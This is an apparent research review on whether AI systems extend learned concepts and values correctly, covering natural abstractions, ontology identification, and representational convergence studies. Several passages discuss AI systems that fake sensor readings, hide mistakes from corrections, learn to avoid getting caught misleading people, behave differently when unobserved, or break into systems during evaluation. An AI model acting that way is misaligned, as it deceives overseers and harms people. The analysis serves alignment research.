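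Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, applied an earlier version to the video game in which an AI learns to run right instead of collecting the coin. Their agent explored 50 new levels with the coin in random places and no reward. It came up with two possible goals, reaching the right-hand end and reaching the coin, and a person chose between them by looking at two images. The agent then practised with the chosen goal. The researchers tested each agent on 50,000 levels:

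| Agent | Levels where it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Always moves right | 55.50% |
| Ordinary training | 59.13% |
| Pursues both goals, no human answer | 65.42% |
| Pursues the goal a person chose | 71.70% |

The baseline is high because an agent running right often hits the coin by accident. The last agent sometimes turned back for a coin it had passed, whereas the ordinary agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall. A single answer from a person made a large difference, but the agent still missed more than a quarter of the coins, so the paper's full title overstates the result when it says that this solves the problem.

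In the 2023 paper, the agent was eventually supposed to choose the right goal by itself. In the 2025 paper, people still choose it using a few labels, but the researchers also test ACE on a problem closer to AI safety. An AI is supposed to protect a diamond but might fool the sensors instead, and a classifier has to tell real successes from faked ones. The classifier's labelled examples all come from cases where the sensors can be trusted, and its examples from untrusted cases have no labels. ACE came within one percentage point of the best specialised method in AUC, and it came second on a similar task with written stories. It used no sensor readings from the untrusted cases, so it might still work on an AI too careful to leave traces of failed tampering.

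In nearly all of these tests, the researchers already knew which two concepts the system should separate. For the bird pictures, they even used the test labels to decide which classifier represented which concept. The results are good evidence that the right concept can be among the candidates when unlabelled examples reveal the difference, but much weaker evidence about concepts whose possible extensions nobody has listed.

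### An extender that never makes a mistake

*Implications of automated ontology identification* considers what would follow if developers had a much better extender. A powerful AI predicts the results of plans for guarding a diamond, and people want to know whether the diamond will really be in the vault. They can answer this for a set of easy plans. An algorithm learns from their answers, reads further answers out of the AI's internal calculations, and comes with two guarantees:

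- It never says "yes" when the right answer is "no", though it may say "no" when the right answer is "yes".
- It says "yes" to at least one case outside the easy set.

This sounds modest. But every new "yes" is certain to be correct, so the developers can add those cases to the easy set and run the algorithm again. If $B_n$ is the set of cases with a "yes" after $n$ rounds, then

$$B_{n+1} = B_n \cup \{\text{new cases}\},$$

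and $B_{n+1}$ still contains no mistakes. As long as the developers can always find an AI whose calculations contain what the next step needs, the process has nowhere to stop until it gets every case right. From answers about ordinary diamonds, it would learn how people ought to extend the word "diamond" to situations nobody has ever imagined.

According to the post, this is implausible because people extend their concepts to suit their goals. For example, the organisers of a paragliding event distinguished between licensed and unlicensed pilots. Then a very experienced pilot arrived from another country without a local licence. The organisers could sensibly have fitted this pilot into the rules in several ways, and they chose one based on what they were trying to achieve. A system that always extended "licensed pilot" correctly would have to know the organisers' aims, but a list of who had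 a licence wouldn't contain them, so it is unclear where the system would get that information.

One reply is that the system could decline to judge the visitor. Suppose every pilot in the easy set was either both licensed and experienced or neither. The system could detect that the visitor has only one of the two features and abstain, much as a set of classifiers would when they disagree.

The post argues that knowing when to stop also requires knowing what people value. The discussion below it includes an example of a robot that operates on a pet dog and turns its whole body into a mirror image. The dog looks healthy but will starve, because its mirrored biology can't use any food on Earth. Mirroring a diamond does no harm, and neither does turning the dog to face the other way. An owner who had never heard of mirror-image molecules wouldn't think to warn the robot.

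Declining to judge therefore works for differences that appear in ordinary data, such as the difference between having a licence and having experience. It fails for the mirrored dog, because no classifier would have learned to disagree about mirrored dogs without seeing any. Even in the pilot case, the system has to assume that some differences don't matter. For example, if the unlicensed pilots in its examples all happened to be called John, Sarah or Kelly, it should still judge an unlicensed pilot called Peter.

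Another commenter said that the system doesn't need an answer for every strange case, because it can look for plans where the answer is clearly "yes", such as leaving the diamond untouched on its stand, and avoid the others. This is like drawing a tight boundary around known burritos, and it has the same drawback, since the system will reject some good plans for being strange.

With repeated runs, an algorithm could meet the second guarantee forever without learning anything interesting. For example, an algorithm that classifies essays by topic could keep accepting an essay it already knows, with one more blank space added at the end each time. As conceded in the reply under the post, the guarantee would have to cover a share of the remaining cases. Small errors also add up over many rounds. If each round independently had a 99% chance of being free of mistakes, the chance of completing 100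 rounds without a mistake would be about 37%.

A simpler argument doesn't rely on repetition. Two groups of people could agree about every easy case but disagree about a hard one, and the algorithm can be safe for both only if it outputs "no" for that case. The reply was that the same reasoning would rule out learning to tell cats from dogs, which plainly works. But ordinary learning isn't guaranteed never to be wrong. An algorithm with that guarantee needs an assumption about which concepts people are likely to have. The missing information about values may have to come from this assumption, in which case the developers would have to get it right.

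The post doesn't offer a proof, and it acknowledges that either half of its argument could be mistaken.

### Nothing to check values against

In 2026 Armstrong proposed a research programme on *value generalisation*, an AI's ability to extend human values correctly to situations that neither it nor people have seen. The programme starts from the idea that values differ from facts in that an AI can test its beliefs about the world, but no experiment will show that it has extended a value wrongly. If the AI predicts better by tracking atoms than by using concepts such as "human" or "money", it can drop those concepts from its predictions, but something still has to replace "human" in its goals.

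According to Armstrong, people deal with new situations in roughly three steps. They notice that something doesn't fit, work out which features and concepts are relevant, and then weigh these up. Armstrong thinks language models are good at the weighing, but only if someone has already described the situation in the right terms.

To illustrate this, Armstrong adapted the story in which Plato defines a human as a featherless biped and Diogenes holds up a plucked chicken. In the prompt, given to Anthropic's Claude 5 Fable, a man grabs "one of his fellows" by the neck and argues that this fellow is too small, pale and stupid to be a real human. The model identified the similarity to the old story but still classed the fellow as human.

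This is weak evidence, because it comes from one prompt and most people would also assume that somebody's "fellow" was human. A commenter pointed out that anyone at the scene would have seen a chicken, while the model had only a misleading sentence. Armstrong replied that a system for describing scenes would also fail somewhere, as the ones in self-driving cars still do. The proposal adds that future models will face descriptions written to trick them.

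In *Value generalisation Theory of Change*, Armstrong (2026) calls value generalisation vital for alignment and wants developers to build it in explicitly. Armstrong doesn't trust the two alternatives, correcting the AI case by case and making it bigger. Corrections put people's judgement into the AI from outside, and it may learn to hide its mistakes before it learns to avoid them. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) gives some support to the doubt about making the AI bigger. It argues that larger models and simple fine-tuning don't easily remove accidental correlations, because training rewards any feature that reduces the average error.

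*Alignment is proven tractable* (2026) states that people can now convey to a computer both what they mean and what they prefer. Even if that is true, *Value generalisation theory of change* points out that an AI can know which course people would think best without following it. Armstrong hopes to avoid this by making the extended values the AI's goals from the start.

Armstrong's broader claim, that current models lack strong generalisation and mostly remix their training data, is harder to accept. According to the proposal, AI still feels about as close to human-level generality as it did in 2022. But in 2026, AI systems proved mathematical results that experts had failed to prove for decades, and they can't have found those proofs in their training data.

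But success in mathematics doesn't refute the part about values. A program can check a proof line by line, so a system can try thousands of ideas and keep the one that works. In science, experiments also catch some mistakes. There is no such check on whether an AI has extended "flourishing" correctly to a new kind of mind. The results show that models can go well beyond their examples when something catches their mistakes, but not how well they do without that check. Armstrong's programme doesn't depend on models being weak, either. Armstrong thinks the work becomes more urgent if models generalise strongly.

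Armstrong also warns that weak generalisation wouldn't make AI safe, and cites the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an evaluation in July 2026. Those agents used their skills in a harmful way that nobody intended. It is less clear that they extended a concept badly, because agents can break rules they understand.

Asked how to verify that an AI's actions met its moral goals, Armstrong said that a good theory of generalisation would let developers test, and partly prove, that the AI extends values at least as well as any person would. In the earlier interview, Armstrong said that no theory shows this to be possible or impossible. Armstrong's favourite example of success is the path from "all men are created equal" to votes for women. Most people today would agree that this was a success, but they judge it by values that the same process produced.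 As Armstrong put it, what counts as extending a value well is itself a value that has to be extended.

Armstrong acknowledges that this research carries a risk, because whatever helps an AI extend values will probably also help it extend its knowledge of the world, and so make it more capable. He would rather give this ability to a weak system now than to a powerful one later.

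## Whether capable systems' concepts hold widely without special measures

Armstrong wants developers to build value generalisation into AI explicitly. Some researchers think this may be unnecessary for many concepts, because any system that understands the world well enough will use roughly the same concepts as people and extend them in roughly the same way.

### The natural abstraction hypothesis

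The alignment researcher John Wentworth has developed this idea furthest, calling it the *natural abstraction hypothesis*. *Natural Abstractions*, a summary and critique of his work, describes the hypothesis as the claim that many cognitive systems learn to use similar abstractions, meaning summaries that leave out detail.

The argument starts with a box of gas. Every collision between molecules magnifies any uncertainty about where they are going. After a short time, the only facts about the gas that still help to predict anything are the ones that collisions don't change, mainly its total energy, the number of molecules and the volume of the box. An alien or an AI predicting the gas would need the same few numbers. Similarly, a gear has more atoms than anyone could track, but only its angle of rotation affects the rest of the gearbox.

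Wentworth makes three claims:

- For most physical systems, a short summary contains everything relevant to what happens far away.
- People's everyday concepts, such as "tree" and "car", are summaries of this kind.
- Many different kinds of learner arrive at about the same summaries.

Wentworth also expects natural abstractions to be discrete, so that no two are nearly the same. That would help explain how children learn a word from a handful of examples. If there were 100,000 natural concepts and each example ruled out half of the remaining ones, 17 examples would be enough to identify the right one.

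If the hypothesis is true, a concept's domain of validity could extend far beyond its examples, because a learner that found the intended natural concept would be right wherever that concept still made sense. But the learner might find a different natural concept, since one thing can fit several, as Yudkowsky's apple does. "Smile-shaped" is probably a natural concept too, and it includes molecular smiley faces. Wentworth puts the probability that the things people care about are natural abstractions at 85% or more, but is less sure about human values themselves.

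Commenters on Wentworth's original proposal objected that people all have much the same kind of brain and still divide up the world differently. For example, traditional Polynesian navigators keep track of a voyage by picturing a third island, sometimes an imaginary one, and following its position relative to the stars. Some Western anthropologists took this island for an emergency refuge, and the navigators found Western maps just as baffling. Wentworth answers that a mind needn't use every natural abstraction. People on a tropical island may have no concept of snow, but any two people who have the concept will have the same one. This makes the hypothesis easier to defend, but it also means an AI could lack some of the concepts that people need it to have.

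### When one agent's concept translates into another's

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove a theorem about when translation is guaranteed. Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two observations, $X_1$ and $X_2$, but may explain them with different hidden variables, called latents. Alice's latent $\Lambda$ is *natural* if it meets two conditions:

- **Mediation:** once you know $\Lambda$, $X_1$ gives no further information about $X_2$, so $P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\,P(X_2 \mid \Lambda)$.
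- **Redundancy:** you can work out $\Lambda$ from either observation alone, so $\Lambda = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)$.

The temperature of a gas at equilibrium is an example, because two distant parts of the gas have the same temperature but their molecules are otherwise unrelated.

If $\Lambda$ is natural, Alice can be sure that it is a function of whatever latent Bob uses to explain the link between $X_1$ and $X_2$, because Bob's latent must capture everything the two observations have in common, including $\Lambda$. The conditions are also necessary. Bob could use $X_1$ or $X_2$ itself as the latent, so Alice has no guarantee unless each one alone is enough to work out $\Lambda$.

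The theorem still holds approximately when there are small errors. Suppose Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, and then another 1,000 times. If every bias is equally likely, the same side comes up more often in both rounds about 98% of the time. Anyone whose model explains why the rounds resemble each other must therefore have nearly enough information to say which side comes up more often.

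A natural latent doesn't always exist. Two sisters tend to have similar heights, but one sister's height isn't enough to work out the genes and upbringing they share, so nothing meets both conditions exactly. Alice and Bob also have to agree on their predictions and on how to split up the observations.

The most serious limit on where a concept holds is that the theorem applies to one distribution of observations, and a powerful AI could change that distribution. "Mother" was a good summary until reproductive technology separated the roles it covered. Byrnes similarly argues that to judge a new technology, an AI needs an opinion about a future world in which people already use it, and that world may have different natural abstractions from ours.

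### Comparing what networks learn

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the *Platonic representation hypothesis*, which is that networks converge on a shared representation of reality as they become more capable, even when their training data and objectives differ. One way to test this is to give two networks the same sentences, measure how much each network's activations differ between every pair of sentences, and correlate the two sets of differences. A correlation of 1 means the networks rank the pairs in the same order.

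In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found that standard measures of similarity give higher scores to bigger networks even when they have no more in common. After they corrected for this, most of the apparent convergence in the overall layout disappeared. Networks for images and for text still agreed on which items were neighbours, but not on how far apart they were. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) replies that such comparisons change both the scale and the kind of structure they measure. When relations between items were compared at both scales, agreement survived the correction and generally grew with the models' capacity, but it weakened considerably when distances also had to match.

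The agreement is also rather coarse. Wu and Khosla (2026), in *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, used one measure at every scale to compare 16 language models:

| Pairs of sentences included | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Each sentence with its nearest 0.5% | 0.10 |
| Each sentence with its nearest 20% | 0.31 |
| All pairs | 0.53 |

This is compatible with the work of Gröger and colleagues, who asked how agreement changes as models become more capable. But it suggests that two models may agree that a smile is more like a frown than like a galaxy, yet disagree about which things are most like a smile. Yudkowsky's rules A and B differ over this finer kind of distinction. Agreement also fell when Wu and Khosla replaced ordinary sentences with word lists or grammatical nonsense.

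The models might resemble each other because they learned from similar data, not because the world has only one good description. Nearly all of them train on text, photographs and code that people made. *Causes and Consequences of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models* (2025) supports this explanation. In its experiments, networks became more alike as more of their training data overlapped, while the task, architecture and amount of data stayed fixed.

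Networks can also agree because they are all missing the same information. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang et al., 2025) compared 59 models of molecules, materials and proteins. On materials like those in their training data, the better models had similar representations, while the weaker ones each differed in their own way. On molecules very unlike that data, nearly all the models converged on a representation containing little information. By one measure of overall similarity, they agreed more on these unfamiliar molecules than on familiar materials, while the one model the researchers checked for accuracy made larger errors. Convergence between models is therefore poor evidence that a concept still holds, for much the same reason that agreement within an ensemble is.

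Comparisons with people are more informative but rarer. *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization in AI Models* (2026) reports that vision models that generalise better resemble each other more and better match activity in people's visual cortex. But *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026) finds that models and people agree less as pictures become more distorted, though how much less varies greatly between models. On very blurred pictures, people often did better than the models, and the models' mistakes were least like people's.

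### Concepts about action, reflection and value

All of this evidence concerns describing things. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), Wentworth guesses that Yudkowsky basically rejects the natural abstraction hypothesis, and gives a 10–20% chance that Yudkowsky is right. If human concepts didn't translate into an AI's, Wentworth would find a 99% chance of catastrophe reasonable. In that case, even an AI that wanted to keep humans around would follow its own idea of "human", and might replace people with something that fitted that idea but used fewer resources.

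Yudkowsky replied under the post that some kinds of concepts should match ours better than others. An AI's concepts for predicting the natural world will probably overlap with ours, so he wouldn't be surprised to find thoughts about electrons in it. Concepts about what one can do with things should match less well. The worst matches should be *reflective* concepts, whose boundaries depend on the mind that uses them. Whether a book or a proof is "easy to understand", for example, depends on the reader, and an AI that has nothing like effort may have no such concept. Yudkowsky counts human values as heavily reflective, along with *corrigibility*, an AI's willingness to let people correct it.

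*Refining the multimodality of semantic representations* (Ciaccio and Rinaldi, 2025) describes a study that roughly tests part of this prediction. Xu and colleagues had four language models rate about 4,000 words and compared the ratings with people's. Agreement was lowest for how much a word involves moving parts of the body, such as the hand or foot, and somewhat higher for how much it involves the senses. This fits Yudkowsky's view of concepts about action. But agreement was highest for a group of dimensions that included how pleasant and how exciting a word is, which depend on people's reactions.

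A model may be able to report people's reactions without using them in its own thinking. Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026), in *The Grounding Gap*, repeated experiments in which people list whatever comes to mind for abstract words such as "justice". They sorted the answers into types, such as emotions, social situations and word associations, and compared 21 language models with people:

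| Task | Best model's correlation with people | Estimated correlation between groups of people |
|---|---|---|
| Listing associations for 293 nouns | 0.37 | 0.97 |
| Listing associations for 236 other abstract words | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| Rating 751 nouns on 14 given dimensions | 0.76 | 0.89 |

Larger models did better at rating words but not reliably better at listing associations as a person would. In free listing, they relied too much on associations between words and mentioned feelings too rarely. They also resembled each other more than they resembled people. Listing associations is very different from making decisions, but the difference between the rating and listing results shows that a model can represent what people connect with a concept and still use the concept differently.

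The main objection to Yudkowsky's reply is that an AI can't predict people well without modelling what they value. To predict the mistakes students will make on a maths problem, it helps to know the right answer. Similarly, an AI that predicts people's clumsy attempts to explain their values would do better if it knew what they were trying to say. People could presumably also learn what an alien species finds easy to understand without finding the same things easy themselves.

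Wentworth later agreed that an AI wouldn't use "easy to understand" the way people do, but thought this mattered little for hard science and engineering, the first uses Wentworth has in mind for a strong AI. Wentworth also suspects that corrigibility has a simple core that isn't reflective.

Yudkowsky also worries that developers may be unable to aim an AI at a concept even if the AI has it. Wentworth doesn't expect ordinary training to aim an AI reliably either, so they mainly disagree about whether the AI will have the right concept for developers to find.

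### When the overseer leaves

In another online debate about Wentworth's ideas, one participant imagined the worst case, an AI whose concepts are nothing like ours because it represents everything as quantum fields. Developers train it to match a moral philosopher's judgements and penalise it for every difference. They can't find the philosopher in its model and tell it to defer to that person, because they would see only fields. They have to hope that the AI's best way to match the judgements is to model the philosopher's beliefs.

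Several other things match just as well during training:

| What the AI has learned to track | With the philosopher there | After the philosopher has left |
|---|---|---|
| The philosopher's beliefs | The right judgements | What the philosopher would have said |
| Sound waves in one part of the room | The right judgements | Whatever noise is in the room |
| The memory of a computer that holds the philosopher's books | The right judgements | Whatever has replaced the books |

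Suppose the AI has learned to track the sound waves. After the philosopher leaves, it can keep predicting them perfectly, so it makes no noticeable mistake. But its goal now has nothing to do with moral philosophy, and it can still search for whatever scores highest. Experimenters would struggle to detect the problem in advance, because they are present to supply judgements whenever they run an experiment.

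The other participant in the debate raised several objections:

- The AI could accurately answer any question of the form "Would a person accept this?", so developers could state its goal in those terms.
- Developers normally test a model on data they held back, and retrain it if it does badly.
- Training documents are largely independent of each other, so a model gains little by learning where the computer that stores one of them is.
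- A model that failed on everything written after its training would lose its developers money, and they would fix it.
- Someone could always be present.

The last suggestion is impractical for a product with millions of users, and some plans are too complicated for anyone to judge. Held-back data don't settle the matter either, because an overseer labels them too. The objection about documents is better, because training on many writers in many places makes it hard for a model to succeed by tracking one room, and no computer could simulate a philosopher from quantum fields.

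But the tank story shows that an AI can make this kind of mistake without alien physics. Byrnes's argument about punishing AIs for breaking rules is closer to the overseer's case. The rule "don't get caught misleading people" fits the same feedback as "don't mislead people". Byrnes doubts that the intended rule is simpler, and expects the AI to learn "don't get caught" sooner because it is directly connected to what people do when they notice the AI misleading them. Developers can test for this to some extent by letting the AI act unobserved and reviewing a recording afterwards, but the test doesn't work for actions that nobody would ever understand or discover.

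### Typical faces and highest-scoring faces

Katja Grace, whose doubts about whether human values are fragile are cited by Carlsmith, has offered human faces as a reason for optimism. Faces are complicated, but networks have learned to produce ones that look entirely real, without leaving out something important such as the nose. If networks can learn faces this well from examples, perhaps they can learn human values too.

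Nate Soares of MIRI replied that the right comparison is with the image that would score as most face-like under the network, which wouldn't look like a person. A commenter disagreed, pointing out that a face generator produces a normal face when its random inputs are all set to zero, their most likely value. Another answered that people want an AI to find a very good plan, not the most likely one. The most likely essay under a language model, for instance, is a single word. Getting a very good essay requires a judge of quality that still works when something searches for the highest score.

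This is the difference between describing and choosing again. A generator only has to produce situations about as often as they occur, according to some distribution $p(s)$. Developers can also combine a generator with a scoring function. Roughly speaking, the combined system produces situations in proportion to

$$p(s)\,e^{\beta U(s)},$$

where $\beta$ is the strength of the guidance. In the earlier example, where U equals V up to 3 and V then falls, the average results are:

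| Guidance $\beta$ | U | V |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.75 |
| 5 | 5 | −1.03 |
| 10 | 10 | −11.00 |

Supporters of Grace's argument in the thread said that modern image generators work like the row with moderate guidance, and that an AI could plan the same way, considering only realistic futures and favouring the good ones. Developers could retrain the scoring function as the AI learned to imagine stranger futures.

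The critic thought this works for faces because faces are common in the training pictures. The critic predicted that if developers trained a generator on every kind of picture except faces and then guided it towards faces, the results would be nightmarish or very hard to get right. The best futures may be just as unlike anything in the training data. Even perfect human labellers wouldn't be enough, because staging a convincing fake could be easier for an AI than doing a difficult task.

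Grace's argument undermines the old worry that a learned concept must be missing some vital feature. Several people in the thread said they had never had that worry, and had always thought an advanced AI would know people's values without caring about them. The argument gives less support to using a learned concept as a goal, because a face generator never has to produce the highest-scoring face.

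### What people consult when they judge "flourishing"

In 2023, Byrnes proposed finding an agent's concept of human flourishing and making the agent want it. By 2025, Byrnes had become more pessimistic. If the agent's desires keep adjusting to its rewards, they will also adjust to the mistakes in those rewards. For example, an agent rewarded for people's approval might kidnap their families to get it. If developers stop the adjustment, the desire they installed has to keep working even as the agent's concepts change with learning.

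Suppose the agent considers persuading an unhappy religious fundamentalist to give up their faith. Doing so would fit some of the associations of "flourishing" and conflict with others. A person would think about it from several angles, notice how each one felt, and eventually reach a view. Byrnes isn't sure what the agent would do. It might form a preference more or less at random, or dislike every option and do nothing. It might also replace its confused concept with new ones it had no feelings about.

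According to Byrnes, people underestimate this problem because a concept like "flourishing" always seems to them to extend correctly to new cases. The word is partly a synonym for "good", so when people ask whether some strange future counts as human flourishing, they consult their own moral reactions and say yes if the future seems good to them. "Helpful" and "human values" work the same way. An agent without those reactions would have only its learned associations, and might make mistakes that seem obvious to us.

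Byrnes's theory of compassion also suggests how people might avoid the absent-overseer problem. The brain has built-in detectors for faces, voices and touch, and uses them to train a more general sense that another person is involved. On this theory, the general sense learns only while someone is physically present. The rest of the time it stays active but doesn't change, so people can care about friends in another city, or even aliens they could never meet, without gradually learning that harming them has no cost. An AI whose rewards depend only on visible behaviour would gradually learn that harming people has no cost when nobody can see it.

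Commenters replied that language models already judge unusual moral cases well. One guessed that if Byrnes and most other people each spent a day reflecting on possible futures, Byrnes's judgement would be closer to the answer from Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus than to most people's. Another would rather the world were ruled by a being with Claude Opus's morality than by a randomly chosen human. This commenter thought that much of morality comes from culture and argument, and that consulting one's own reactions doesn't reliably give good answers, since for most of history people lived alongside slaves and felt little compassion for them. Byrnes found this comment persuasive enough to say that the account of the illusion might need rethinking.

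Beren Millidge argues in an essay that alignment will probably generalise further than capabilities. Byrnes expected readers to raise this essay, and he answers that a question about a strange science-fiction future is in distribution for a language model, because the internet is full of science fiction and people's reactions to it. He says a truly new case would be as foreign to the model as today's world would be to an ancient Egyptian.

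That may be right, but it makes the claim hard to test, because any case that people can describe will resemble something they have written. One possible test is to train a model only on text from before 1900 and ask it when a patient on a ventilator is dead. Even then, people's own answers might not be a good standard. An ancient Egyptian, for example, might think we had extended morality very badly because we no longer worship Ra.

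Research on current models gives a mixed picture even for ordinary cases:

- *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) finds that models from the Ai2 institute learn structured moral concepts from text alone. The structure doesn't match a standard grouping in moral psychology, and it links caring for others with sanctity, which that grouping separates.
- *Value Entanglement* (2026) reports that some models confuse different kinds of good. Its authors wrote sentences whose moral value varied independently of their grammar or of the price of objects in the background, and asked models and people to rate them.
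- *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) finds that a model's moral judgements vary with the language of the question, and match the values of native speakers only patchily.

People also disagree with each other about morality, so none of this refutes the comparison with a randomly chosen human. But it suggests that the model may not have a single moral concept that developers could find and install.

Byrnes also replies, more broadly, that today's language models are basically fine because they learned by imitating people. He expects future systems to rely much more on reinforcement learning, or to drop imitation altogether. He also expects competition to favour AIs that are more determined and more willing to bend rules. If so, good moral judgement in current chatbots would be weak evidence about the systems he worries about.

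### Whether failures would be blatant or mild

Byrnes finds mild agreement that an AI optimising a flawed reward too hard would fail in an obvious and extreme way. It might, for example, fill the galaxy with the equivalent of a DeepDream picture. There is much less agreement about an AI that wants a roughly right concept and then extends it badly. Some people expect the same kind of disaster. Others expect the AI to drift off course gradually, make philosophical mistakes, or produce a good future that falls well short of the best one. Christiano and Oliver Habryka have had a version of this argument, in which Habryka expected the more extreme failures, about whether AIs might turn out to be slightly kind.

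Byrnes leans towards expecting blatant failure, partly because of the illusion about "flourishing" and partly because many common-sense ideas about what is good seem to Byrnes to rest on confused notions, such as free will, that won't survive a better understanding of the world. Byrnes admits to having no crisp argument for this. A failure that sounds mild can also be terrible. For example, people lived for thousands of years by the philosophical mistake that slavery is fine.

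If a model's concepts change only mildly when extended to strange cases, people should still be able to understand and dispute a more capable model's verdicts on those cases. Researchers who look inside the model should also find human concepts that remain fairly easy to translate, as Wentworth expects. If the concepts extend badly, Yudkowsky's reply suggests that concepts for actions will translate less well than those for electrons, and those for values worse still. The translation may also keep getting worse as models improve.

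Byrnes also expects that what an agent ends up wanting may depend on accidents of training, such as the order in which it learns things or the random seed. Researchers could test this by training several copies of a model differently and comparing their answers on cases far from anything in the data. The cases need to be unfamiliar because both sides already expect today's chatbots to answer well on questions that people have often written about. Widely varying answers would support Byrnes. Similar answers would support the optimists, but less strongly, because copies trained on the same text can share a mistake.
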